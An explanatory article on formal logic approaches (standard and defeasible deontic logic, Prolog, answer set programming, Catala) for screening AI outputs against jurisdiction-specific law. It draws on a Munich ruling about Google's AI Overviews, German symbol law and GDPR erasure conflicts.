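# Formal norm representations for screening AI outputs against jurisdiction-specific law

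## What it means to screen an AI output against the law

Screening an AI output against the law means checking a text or image that a model has produced, before a user receives it or a program acts on it, and then passing it, blocking it or escalating it to a person. The check compares the output with norms, which are legal rules that oblige, forbid or permit something under stated conditions. Norms belong to a jurisdiction, which is a territory or union with its own law and courts, such as Germany, the European Union or Texas. Displaying a swastika in public is normally a crime in Germany and normally protected speech in the United States, so a company that offers one chatbot in both countries cannot use the same list of forbidden outputs for both.

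There are two broad ways to check an AI output against the law. In direct judgment, a language model reads the output, with or without the legal text, and reaches a verdict through free-form reasoning. The other way uses a formal norm representation, which is a norm written in a logic or programming language with fixed meaning so that a program can apply it. Such a rule consists of predicates, yes-or-no conditions like "the text names a living person". Once every predicate has an answer for the output, a solver (a program that works out what follows from formal rules and facts) derives the verdict. The same answers always lead to the same verdict, and a lawyer can trace which condition produced it. However, somebody has to write the rules, and something, quite possibly a language model, still has to answer the predicates.

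### Why providers face legal risk

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May 2026, the Regional Court Munich I rejected a defence that search engines have long used to limit their liability for harmful content, namely that somebody else wrote it. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's search engine generates alongside its list of links. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publishing house together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete function suggested, produced an overview that began by answering yes, listed the features of the alleged scam and ended with advice on what to do about it. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious firms that appeared in the overview, and the first source did not mention the publisher.

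Google argued that it only displays other people's information and is therefore liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had set that standard for ordinary search results in 2018, but the Munich judges refused to extend it to the overview. They reasoned that the overview used its own wording and structure, that it contained statements that appeared on none of the linked pages, and that only Google influences the algorithms that produce it. They held Google liable as a direct disturber, German law's term for someone whose own conduct causes the infringement, whether or not they are at fault. The EU's liability exemption for hosting services did not protect Google, and the judges rejected the argument that users could check the linked pages themselves.

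The judges also found that Google could check such text, at least by comparing the overview with the pages behind it, so they declined to limit its duty to obvious violations. They left open whether the duty begins only after a complaint, since the publisher had complained twice, by email and through Google's online form. The ruling therefore doesn't establish a general duty to screen every output in advance, but it does reject, at least in that court, the idea that a provider can't reasonably be expected to check.

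The order forbids eight specific statements about the publishing house and seven about a second company it owns, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court rejected the rest of the application. The order is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability far from ordinary. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), treats the judgment as one of two recent German decisions in a debate that has only begun.

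A second case, Like Company v Google, is the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) proposes a solution, which the judges are free to reject. Like Company runs Hungarian web portals, one of which published an article in July 2023 about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user then asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article. The company sued under a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications.

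That right covers the way a publication tells a story and leaves the bare facts free. Szpunar's test therefore has two parts, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The first is whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. The second is whether the answer only relates facts or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Like Company's example does not appear to meet this test, because much of Gemini's summary, including the length, width and depth of a dolphin pool, had no basis in the article.

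The Munich overview was unlawful because it strayed from its sources, while a chatbot's answer would infringe the press publishers' right by staying too close to them. A generic instruction to be accurate, or to be original, covers only one of these cases. Each norm needs its own predicates, and some of them concern facts outside the text, such as whether an accusation is true or how the chatbot obtained an article.

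Szpunar also proposed that a chatbot's provider should be liable for infringing uses when those uses are inherent in its business model, or when it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating in November 2026. If they agree with it, the quality of a provider's screening could help decide whether it is liable.

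### A worksheet with a swastika

Suppose a teacher in Germany asks a chatbot for a history worksheet on the 1930s, and the worksheet includes an image containing a swastika. Should a screener allow the worksheet?

Section 86 of the German Criminal Code forbids distributing the propaganda material of unconstitutional organisations, but covers only material whose content attacks the free democratic basic order or the idea of understanding between peoples. Section 86a, the provision relevant to the worksheet, deals with the symbols of such organisations. It carries a penalty of up to three years in prison or a fine, and the basic offence covers only acts within Germany, according to the statutory text reprinted by bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education.

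*Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, explains the offence. Section 86a covers the public use of swastikas, SS runes, the Hitler salute and slogans such as "Sieg Heil". It applies whether or not the person using them approves of Nazism, because the legislature wanted to make the symbols themselves taboo. A screener that finds no praise of Hitler in the worksheet has therefore not yet shown that the worksheet is lawful.

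The worksheet may fall under an exception that German lawyers call the social adequacy clause, which section 86a borrows from section 86. Under this clause, an act is not an offence if it serves civic education, the defence against unconstitutional efforts, art or science, research or teaching, reporting on current events or history, or similar purposes. A history worksheet for a class is a very clear case of teaching.

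The courts have added a second exception to section 86a for displays that obviously and unambiguously express opposition to the organisation. An observer must see the opposition at first glance, so it is not enough that opposition is the likelier reading. Swastikas being crushed by a boot or thrown into a bin have met this test, but a drawing that combined the EU flag with a swastika did not. Somebody who sprays swastikas on a political party's posters will usually commit the offence, even if they meant to insult the party.

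Leaving out some detail, the law so far fits on one line:

forbidden(x) ← symbol(x) ∧ public(x) ∧ ¬purpose(x) ∧ ¬opposition(x)

In words, output x is forbidden if it contains a symbol of an unconstitutional organisation, the use is public, no protected purpose applies and opposition is not evident. For the worksheet the answer to "purpose" is yes, so the solver cannot derive "forbidden", whatever the other answers are. Now let the user ask for a sheet of stickers with the same image, to hand out in the street. "Purpose" and "opposition" come out as no, the other two as yes, and the solver derives the prohibition. (Logicians would more often write the exceptions as separate rules that defeat a general ban, which is the idea behind defeasible rules.)

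The solver's part is trivial, but the four predicates are harder to specify, and even the one that looks easiest has a legal definition. Court headnotes in HRRS, an online journal of German criminal case law, define a symbol as something visible or audible by which the organisation refers to itself and its aims. A sign qualifies if the organisation has adopted it, even if lawful groups also use it or it appears in an entirely different setting. A programmer who wants to allow innocent contexts must therefore use one of the other predicates. "Public" is also difficult to apply, since a reply in a private chat reaches one person, who may then print thirty copies for a class.

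### Two tasks that look alike

Suppose the chatbot adds a line under the worksheet: "Note that German law bans swastikas in teaching materials." The screener could now check either of two things.

Screening could mean checking whether the output is itself unlawful. The output is then the conduct to which the norm applies, and the predicates describe the output and its circumstances, as in the formula above. Screening could also mean checking whether what the output states about a rule is correct. The output is then a claim about the norm, and the solver checks whether that claim follows from the rules. The added line fails this second check because the social adequacy clause covers teaching. But it breaks no prohibition in section 86a, because a wrong sentence about a symbol does not display the symbol. Conversely, a sticker with a large swastika above a flawless summary of section 86a would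 pass the second check but could still be a crime to distribute.

People confuse checking whether an AI output states the law correctly with checking whether the output itself breaks the law, because both involve a legal text, an AI output and a verdict. But a system can be good at one and useless at the other. To check a chatbot's answer to an employee's question about parental leave, a solver needs the employee's length of service and a few similar facts, which the employee has probably typed in using much the same terms as the rule. To check whether an image breaks section 86a of the German Criminal Code, a system has to decide what the image shows and what purpose it serves.

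The Munich case is an example of an unlawful output. The overview made a false statement about a company but no claim about a rule. The falsity mattered because German law generally requires people to tolerate damaging statements of fact only if they are true.

### Two kinds of error

A screener can fail by false approval, which passes an output that breaks or misstates the rule, or by false block, which stops an output that is lawful or correct. The two errors harm different people. After a false approval, the publisher in Munich is described as a fraud and the provider may face a fine. When a false block leaves a teacher without a worksheet, usually nobody sues.

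That encourages providers to block too much. Suppose 1,000 worksheets contain a swastika and 990 of them are lawful. A filter that blocks them all makes no false approvals but 990 false blocks. A filter that passes them all makes no false blocks and is right 99% of the time, but it makes ten false approvals. A provider therefore learns little from one low error rate or a high overall accuracy unless it also knows the other error rate and the share of outputs that are unlawful. Escalating doubtful cases to a person can lower both error rates if that person decides better than the program and has enough time.

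Research papers use conflicting terms for these errors. In some, a "positive" is an output the screener has flagged as a violation, while in others it is an output the screener has accepted. A "false positive" can therefore mean either a lawful output that was flagged, which is a nuisance, or an unlawful output that was accepted, which is the most dangerous error.

| Error | "Positive" means a violation found | "Positive" means an output accepted |
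| --- | --- | --- |
| False approval | false negative | false positive |
| False block | false positive | false negative |

### The case for formal screening

The argument for using formal rules depends on six premises. If any of the first four fails, the verdict can be wrong even if the solver's logic is sound.

1. *The law can be expressed formally.* Section 86a alone calls for a prohibition and two ways out of it. Other norms conflict with each other, or impose new duties on someone who has already broken an old one.
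2. *The applicable law can be selected.* The Munich judges took several steps to arrive at German law, among them finding that the EU's regulation on non-contractual liability leaves out violations of personality rights. A screener has to reach a comparable result for every user, perhaps without knowing where the user is.
3. *The rules can be written correctly and kept current.* The text that bpb reprints has the social adequacy clause as paragraph 3 of section 86. It is now paragraph 4, so a program that still cites paragraph 3 points to the wrong place, even though the protected purposes are the same.
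4. *Outputs can be matched to the rules' terms.* Something must decide that this image shows a banned symbol and that this worksheet serves teaching.
5. *The result beats direct judgment.* If a language model answers the predicates, its mistakes enter the formal system as well, next to any mistakes in the rules. Formal screening has to gain more from exact reasoning than it loses in translation.
6. *It works in practice.* A formula that handles one worksheet correctly is a long way from a system that a regulator or a company relies on every day, at a cost it is willing to pay.

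## Obligations, violations and exceptions in formal logic

In the one-line version of section 86a, "forbidden" is an ordinary predicate, and renaming it would not change what the solver can derive. The formula doesn't connect what is forbidden to what is permitted or obligatory, and nothing follows from it once somebody has shown the symbol anyway. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, supplies such connections. Whether the law can be expressed formally depends a good deal on whether those connections are the right ones.

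### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic goes back to a paper that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It adds a single operator to ordinary logic, O(a), which means that a is obligatory. Permission and prohibition follow by definition:

- P(a), "a is permitted", means ¬O(¬a): there is no obligation to avoid a.
- F(a), "a is forbidden", means O(¬a): there is an obligation to avoid a.

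Logicians explain O with a set of ideal worlds in which everybody fulfils every duty. O(a) holds when a is true in all of these worlds. It follows that every logical truth is obligatory, which is harmless, and that if O(a → b) and O(a) both hold, then O(b) holds too. The axiom with legal content is O(a) → P(a), which says that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Given the definition of permission, this is equivalent to ¬(O(a) ∧ O(¬a)), so nobody can have a duty to do something and also a duty not to do it.

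Standard deontic logic is enough for plain prohibitions. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) uses it to encode parts of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI. An automated prover confirmed the example judgments that follow from the article, and a second tool found counterexamples to those that don't.

### Chisholm's paradox

The trouble starts with duties that arise from a breach. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this with four sentences about a man who ought to help his neighbours. Here is the same pattern with a chatbot:

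- The chatbot ought not to publish a certain defamatory claim: O(¬publish).
- It ought to be that if the chatbot does not publish the claim, it does not issue a correction: O(¬publish → ¬correct). (Correcting an accusation that nobody has read would spread it.)
- If the chatbot publishes the claim, it ought to correct it: publish → O(correct).
- The chatbot publishes the claim: publish.

The four sentences are compatible in ordinary English, and none follows from the others, but in standard deontic logic they contradict each other. The ban on publishing and the rule against needless corrections together yield O(¬correct). The published claim and the duty to correct published claims together yield O(correct). The axiom does not allow both obligations to hold. Since everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, a solver could derive that any output is both forbidden and permitted.

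Rewriting the sentences doesn't help. If the programmer writes the duty to correct as O(publish → correct), with the operator in front, the contradiction disappears, but the formula already follows from the ban on publishing, so it adds nothing. Worse, O(publish → repeat) follows from the ban in the same way, so it also "ought to be" that if the chatbot publishes the claim, it repeats it. If the programmer instead writes the rule against needless corrections as ¬publish → O(¬correct), the formula is true merely because the chatbot did publish, so it adds nothing either.

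The contradiction disappears if the chatbot need not, rather than must not, correct a claim it never published. Lawniczak, who finds the same pattern in the AI Act, notes that "need not" may be a better reading in such cases. But the logic still combines the two remaining duties into O(¬publish ∧ correct), a duty both not to publish the claim and to correct it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. Governatori and Rotolo prevent it in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity* by combining two obligations only if neither depends on a violation of the other.

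Standard deontic logic fails most of the field's benchmark examples, according to *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023).

### Duties that arise from a breach

The chatbot's duty to correct is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises because somebody violated another obligation. Article 20 of the AI Act contains one. High-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements, and a provider with reason to believe its system does not must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The new duty can also fall on someone other than the violator. Under Article 36, if a body that assesses AI systems fails in its obligations, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment.

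A screener needs these duties as soon as an unlawful output has got through. The Munich publishing house complained twice about text that was already online, and a rule set with only a ban can then show only that the provider has broken it. A screener that applies only the ban may well block a correction too, because a correction usually repeats the accusation in order to withdraw it.

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, deal with this through a new operator, ⊗. The expression a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory and that, if a does not happen, b is obligatory as its repair. The chain can continue with a repair for the failed repair. For the chatbot, the chain is ¬publish ⊗ correct. (Whether a correction really makes good a defamatory claim depends on national law; assume here that it does.) Governatori and Rotolo sort situations into three grades, which come out as follows:

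| What happened | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| The chatbot did not publish the claim | ideal |
| It published the claim and corrected it | sub-ideal |
| It published the claim and did not correct it | non-ideal |

An ordinary "or" would not distinguish the first two rows, because "don't publish, or correct" lets the chatbot choose either option. The chain keeps the order, and the ban remains in force after the breach, so the case is recorded as a repaired violation.

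Chisholm's contradiction also disappears, because Governatori and Rotolo write the conditions of a norm as facts about what happened. The rule against needless corrections therefore applies only if the chatbot has not published the claim. Since the chatbot has published it, only the duty to correct it remains.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) uses an invoice example to show why a ban and a duty to correct its violation should not simply be written as two separate rules. The customer must pay within seven days, failing that with 5% interest, and failing that with 10% interest. A customer who eventually pays with 10% interest has done what the contract requires, but if each step is a separate rule, they have broken two of the three. If the steps form one chain, they have complied, though to a lower degree.

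This works well for invoices, but I would be careless to extend it to every penalty.

 

Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids credit activities without a licence, with a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Governatori and colleagues encode this as a ban with the penalty as the next link in the chain, so an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty counts as compliant to a lower degree. A regulator might well object that paying the penalty does not make unlicensed lending lawful. The same section also provides for up to two years in prison, which would be odd to treat as repairing the violation. Someone with legal knowledge has to decide whether each sanction makes the situation lawful again.

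Some obligations, which *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) calls perdurant, also remain in force after they are violated. A provider that misses a deadline for taking a text offline, for example, may owe a penalty and still have to remove the text. Obligations in a chain can also differ in timing, which the ⊗ operator alone does not record. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) separates maintenance obligations, such as "do not publish", which a single lapse violates, from achievement obligations, such as "publish a correction", which require a result.

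### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic (DDL) combines these chains with a way of handling exceptions. (Lawniczak uses the same initials for dyadic deontic logic, a different system built on conditional obligations.) It extends defeasible logic, which Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, build from five ingredients:

- Facts are statements that nobody disputes, such as emu(Tweety).
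- Strict rules, written →, have conclusions as certain as their premises: emu(X) → bird(X).
- Defeasible rules, written ⇒, hold unless contrary evidence defeats them: bird(X) ⇒ flies(X).
- Defeaters, written ⇝, can block a conclusion but never establish one: heavy(X) ⇝ ¬flies(X). A bird's weight is a reason to doubt that it flies, but no proof that it doesn't.
- The superiority relation, written >, lists which of two conflicting rules prevails. A rule that birds with broken wings don't fly would be superior to the rule that birds fly.

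To prove a conclusion q defeasibly, the solver first looks for an applicable rule for q, which means a rule whose conditions it has all established. It then goes through every rule for the opposite, ¬q. It must either discard each of these rules, by showing that one of its conditions can't be established, or defeat it with an applicable rule for q that is superior to it. If a single opposing rule survives, the proof fails. (There is a shortcut: if q follows from facts and strict rules alone, the solver need not look at the opposition. If ¬q follows in that way, the defeasible proof of q fails.)

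The rules for q can together defeat all the rules against it, even if no single rule does. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this with the platypus. It is a monotreme and has fur, which are two reasons to call it a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which are two reasons not to. The monotreme rule is superior to the egg rule, and the fur rule is superior to the bill rule. Both opposing rules are therefore defeated, and the solver derives that the platypus is a mammal.

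Governatori and colleagues add rules with deontic conclusions, which can be obligations, written here as O(...), or permissions, written as P(...). Two permissions never conflict, so the law can permit both entering a park and staying out. A permission conflicts with an obligation to do the opposite, so it can act as an exception to that obligation. An obligation does not conflict with a fact, so O(¬publish) and the fact "publish" can both hold, in which case the obligation is violated.

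DDL also has two kinds of permission, while standard deontic logic has one. An act is weakly permitted if the solver cannot derive that it is forbidden, and strongly permitted if an explicit permissive rule allows it. A chatbot's soup recipe is weakly permitted because no rule forbids it. A history worksheet with a swastika needs a strong permission to override the ban on the symbol.

Standard deontic logic has a troublesome axiom that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. For defeasible deontic logic (DDL), Governatori and colleagues instead prove that the solver cannot derive both for the same act, provided that the given facts contain no such clash and the superiority relation has no cycles. They also show that computing time grows linearly with the size of the rule set. Hatschka and colleagues single out DDL as having efficient provers and a way to handle exceptions, which most deontic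 logics lack.

Real regulations fit this pattern. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025), a paper on encodings written by language models, gives an example from Australia's consumer code for telecommunications. A provider must not close a customer's complaint unless the customer consents or the provider has complied with one of three other clauses. In DDL, the ban's only condition is that there is a complaint. Each exception is a separate permission, so the ban does not have to list the exceptions.

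### The worksheet as a set of rules

The worksheet from the first section can now be written in DDL. Let "show" stand for delivering the output with its symbol, and reduce the social adequacy clause to teaching:

- r1: symbol, public ⇒ O(¬show)
- r2: teaching ⇒ P(show)
- r3: symbol, public, souvenir ⇒ O(¬show)
- r2 > r1 and r3 > r2

Rule r1 is the prohibition in section 86a, and r2 is the exception for teaching. Rule r3, which excludes anything sold as a souvenir from that exception, is invented, because the statute has no third level of this kind. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) points out that defeasible logic can represent exceptions to exceptions and so on.

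The first case is the ordinary worksheet, whose facts are symbol, public and teaching. To prove P(show), the solver finds that r2 applies, because teaching is a fact. Two rules support the opposite. Rule r1 applies, but r2 is superior and defeats it. Rule r3 requires a souvenir, which is not among the facts, so the solver discards it. The worksheet is explicitly permitted and passes.

Suppose a shop sells the same worksheet as a souvenir, so the facts are symbol, public, teaching and souvenir. To prove O(¬show), the solver can start from r1. The only opposing rule, r2, also applies. Rule r1 can't defeat r2, but r3 can, just as the fur rule defeats an opposing rule that the monotreme rule can't. The worksheet is therefore forbidden, and the screener blocks it.

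Rule r3 has to repeat the conditions "symbol" and "public", or it would forbid souvenirs with no symbol on them. It also has to be an obligation rule rather than a defeater, because in Governatori and colleagues' version of the logic, only an obligation rule can overcome a permission when proving a ban.

The courts' second exception, for evident opposition to the organisation, needs one more rule, r4: opposition ⇒ P(show), with r4 > r1. But suppose a shop sells a souvenir T-shirt on which a boot crushes a swastika. Both r3 and r4 apply, and because no priority between them is listed, the solver can prove neither the ban nor the permission. The shirt is then weakly permitted, and a screener that blocks only on a proven ban will pass it because the priority is missing. Lawyers have general principles for setting such priorities, but DDL does not include them, so someone has to enter each priority.

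### When a fact is missing

A rule with an unrecorded condition does not apply. What this does to the verdict depends on which rule contains the condition:

| Actual case | Missing fact | What the solver derives | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worksheet for a class | teaching | O(¬show) | false block |
| Stickers for the street | public | neither a ban nor a permission | false approval |
| Worksheet sold as a souvenir | souvenir | P(show) | false approval |

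The screener is too strict when a condition of the exception is missing and too lenient when a condition of a ban is missing. Requiring a strong permission before passing any output would stop the stickers but not the souvenir, and it would also block the soup recipe and almost everything else a chatbot writes.

A better safeguard is to distinguish "no" from "unknown" before the solver starts. The screener can run the rules once with the unknown predicate set to true and once without it, and escalate the output if the verdict changes. For the stickers, the verdict depends on whether their use is public, so a person should look at them. Each further unknown doubles the number of runs, but three or four unknowns still require only 8 or 16 runs of a fast program.

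In compensation chains as Governatori and colleagues define them, a duty counts as violated unless its fulfilment is on record. A solver given the rule ⇒ O(¬publish ⊗ correct) and no facts therefore derives a duty to correct a claim that nobody has published. To prevent this, the programmer has to enter ¬publish as a fact whenever the chatbot has not published the claim.

False facts do as much damage as missing ones. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, used DDL to govern a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. Their rules forbid the centre cell, permit it when a sign is green, and oblige a cube that is there unlawfully to leave. The planner discarded every move it predicted would break the rules. The cube still stayed out of illegal cells in only 64.7% of runs, though this was 5.9 times the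 rate without legal rules. The logic worked as intended, but errors in the predicted position had put false facts into the solver. Adding a safety margin for that uncertainty raised the figure to 88.7%. The results also varied drastically depending on whether the ban was read as applying to the cube's centre or its whole footprint.

### Exceptions in other languages

Rules with exceptions can also be written without DDL. The best-known early attempt is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), which translates a large part of the 1981 Act that determines who is a British citizen into the logic programming language Prolog. Section 11(1) of the Act makes certain people citizens, and section 11(2) excludes some of them. The program defines a predicate for the people whom section 11(2) excludes, and its rule for section 11(1) includes the extra condition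 "not excluded".

Prolog evaluates that "not" through negation as failure, under which "not Q" holds if every attempt to prove Q fails. This suits most exceptions, because it is reasonable to assume that a person is not excluded unless something indicates that they are. Negation as failure relies on the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false.

The method gave the wrong result for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless the contrary is shown. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program fails to show that a parent qualifies and concludes that no parent does. It then treats the contrary as shown and denies the baby citizenship, although the Act is meant to grant it. Sergot and colleagues worked around this by having the program prompt its user for the negative information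 once both parents had been identified.

Nationality law mostly defines a status, so the program had little need to represent duties. An ordinary Prolog rule cannot properly represent the prohibitions the Act does contain. For example, the Secretary of State must not deprive a person of citizenship unless satisfied that their remaining a citizen is not conducive to the public good. In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, Kowalski, who had worked on the 1986 program, considered writing this as "if the minister deprives someone, the minister is satisfied". The program would then infer from every deprivation that the minister was satisfied, so it could never find that a minister had broken the rule. He proposed instead treating prohibitions as integrity constraints, which are conditions that the recorded facts must not contradict. A contradiction then signals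 a violation, but it does not determine what the violator must do next. Kowalski left open whether obligations could be handled in the same way.

Answer set programming (ASP) is a relative of Prolog in which the solver searches for sets of conclusions that fit the rules. Hatschka and colleagues encode norms in it as weak constraints. A set of conclusions may break these constraints, but each violation adds a weight, and the solver prefers the set with the lowest total weight. If the chatbot has already published the claim, every set includes the weight for breaking the ban, and the preferred set is one in which the chatbot issues a correction. The programmer has to choose the weights because statutes do not supply them. Conflicting rules can also produce several sets of conclusions, one permitting an output and another forbidding it. ASP can also serve as an engine for DDL. *Modeling Deontic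 Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) cites an implementation that Governatori published in 2024, and the robot experiment also ran on an ASP implementation.

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language built around the way statutes state a general rule first and its exceptions later. Its main example is an American tax rule that lets somebody who sells their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, and lets certain married couples exclude up to $500,000. The programmer writes the general cap beneath the statutory paragraph that sets it, and marks the higher cap as an exception beneath its own paragraph. Exceptions can have further exceptions, so the souvenir rule would fit as well. Each exception is attached to the definition it overrides, so Catala needs no separate superiority relation.

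Catala is also less forgiving than DDL, which is an advantage for screening. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error, where a DDL solver would merely derive nothing. It also stops if it needs an input that nobody has supplied. A screener can turn either stop into an escalation. (The protection is incomplete, because a yes-or-no condition that the program itself defines is false until some rule makes it true.)

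Writing the rules this strictly can expose mistakes, and Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official program for French family benefits. But they designed Catala for what they call computational law, such as taxes and pensions, where the terms are well defined and applying them takes little judgment. A Catala program computes an amount or a yes-or-no answer. It has no operator for obligation and no built-in record of a violation and its repair, so a programmer would have to build both.

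### What remains hard to express

The AI Act is a useful test of the limits of these logics because it mixes many kinds of statement. Besides duties and exceptions, Lawniczak finds duties that bind only providers or importers, duties to do something before a system goes on the market, conditions about what a provider believes, and vague phrases such as "strictly necessary". Each kind has its own logic, and the Act is difficult to formalize because it often combines several kinds in one sentence.

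A programmer writing a screener can often avoid the specialised logics. "The provider has reason to consider the system unlawful" can be a single predicate, without a theory of belief. Sergot and colleagues treated vague terms in much the same way. Their program could assume that such a term applies and give a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This keeps the rules simple and leaves the hard question of whether the predicate holds to whoever supplies its value.

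Lawniczak's experiments suggest that the alternative, a single logic for everything, is still some way off. Dyadic deontic logic handled selected contrary-to-duty obligations from the Act without difficulty. With a logic that also covers agents and time, the software could not find a model to confirm that the encoding was consistent. An extension of dyadic logic with flexible groups of agents had trouble with the contrary-to-duty obligations that the original had handled.

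## Norms that conflict

A DDL solver derives no ban for either the souvenir T-shirt with the crushed swastika or the soup recipe. In the T-shirt's case, two rules conflict and neither has priority over the other, while no rule mentions soup. A lawyer would want to review only the T-shirt, so a screener needs a definition of conflict to treat the two cases differently.

### What counts as a conflict

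In *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, Robaldo and Pozzato (2024) use a definition from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, under which two norms conflict if both hold in a situation and complying with one means violating the other. Their example is a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside. The fire creates a duty to leave and the sandstorm a duty to stay, so everybody in the building will violate one of the two.

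Standard deontic logic treats conflicting norms as a contradiction, which Robaldo and Pozzato think is a mistake. A contradiction describes something that can't exist, like an animal that is both a dog and a cat, but people can face rules that conflict. If one rule requires them to leave a building during a fire and another forbids them to go outside during a sandstorm, they have to break one when both happen at once.

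Some conflicts arise only because of facts that neither norm mentions. Robaldo and Pozzato imagine that the government has banned cash payments and a driver must pay £3 at a parking meter that accepts only cash. The duty to pay and the ban on cash are compatible as written, so a programmer who compares only the rules will miss the conflict.

A permission can also conflict with a ban. Anyone who uses the permission violates the ban, but obeying the ban doesn't violate the permission, because nobody has to use a permission.

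When one of two conflicting norms has priority, it acts as an exception to the other, so following the stronger norm does not violate the weaker one. Robaldo and Pozzato call a conflict irresolvable if neither norm is stronger.

| Situation | What holds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unresolved conflict | Two norms apply, they clash, and neither prevails | The souvenir T-shirt |
| Exception | Two norms clash, and one prevails | The history worksheet |
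| Violation | A norm applies and somebody breaks it | The published defamatory claim |
| Gap | No norm covers the case | The soup recipe |

### Three principles for ranking norms

Lawyers have three traditional principles for setting priorities. Higher law prevails over lower law (*lex superior*), later law over earlier law (*lex posterior*), and more specific law over more general law (*lex specialis*). Each can supply entries for DDL's superiority relation:

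- Higher law: enter a > b if the source of rule a ranks above the source of rule b, as a constitution ranks above a statute.
- Later law: enter a > b if a took effect after b.
- More specific law: enter a > b if every case that falls under a also falls under b, but not the other way round.

The first two need only a rank and a date on every rule. A program can also test specificity by checking whether one rule has all the conditions of another and at least one more, but the result depends on how the programmer wrote the rules. The worksheet's ban had the conditions "symbol" and "public", and its exception had only "teaching", so the program would not classify the exception as more specific. If the programmer had written the exception as "symbol, public, teaching", which gives the same result for every swastika in a public worksheet, the program would have given it priority without the programmer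 having to specify that separately.

The principles can also conflict with each other. A higher norm normally prevails over a later or more specific one, so a new statute doesn't override an old constitution. It is harder to decide between a later general norm and an earlier specific one. Traditionally the specific norm survives unless the legislature meant to replace it, which takes interpretation to determine. A program that applies both principles mechanically enters both a > b and b > a, creating a cycle that DDL's guarantee against contradictory obligations doesn't cover.

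The programmer could rank the principles themselves, with rank first, then specificity, then date. This removes cycles between two rules but not longer ones. Consider three rules of equal rank on how to pay a city's fees:

- a (from 2000): market traders pay in cash.
- b (from 2020): all traders pay by card.
- c (from 2010): non-residents pay by bank transfer.

A market trader who lives outside the city falls under all three rules. Rule a prevails over b because it is more specific. Neither b nor c is more specific than the other, so the later rule, b, prevails. Rule c prevails over a for the same reason. The result is a cycle, a > b > c > a. A program can easily find such cycles, but someone with legal knowledge has to break them.

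### An invoice and a marketing profile

Sometimes a statute specifies which norm takes priority. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as the company no longer needing it. But German tax law requires businesses to keep invoices for eight years.

Imagine a German online shop whose AI agent handles customers' requests. A customer asks the shop to erase everything about her, and the agent proposes to delete her marketing profile and an invoice from two years ago. A screener checks each deletion before it runs, using two rules:

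- g: personal data, ground for erasure ⇒ O(erase)
- t: invoice, less than eight years old ⇒ O(¬erase)

If the shop no longer needs either record for its own business, both rules apply to the invoice. Under Article 17(3)(b), the right to erasure does not apply to the extent that a company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation under EU or member state law. The programmer therefore enters t > g, and the screener blocks the deletion of the invoice. The higher-law principle alone would favour erasure, because EU law takes precedence over national law, and the shop would lose a record that the tax office can ask for.

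The words "to the extent" limit the exception to the data that tax law covers, so the screener has to apply the rules to each record separately. Rule t does not apply to the marketing profile, so its deletion passes. Once the invoice is eight years old, t no longer applies to it, and the shop must erase it too unless another exception covers it.

### OpenAI's chat logs

There may be no such clause for conflicts between legal systems. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including logs it would otherwise have deleted at a user's request or because of privacy law. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025.

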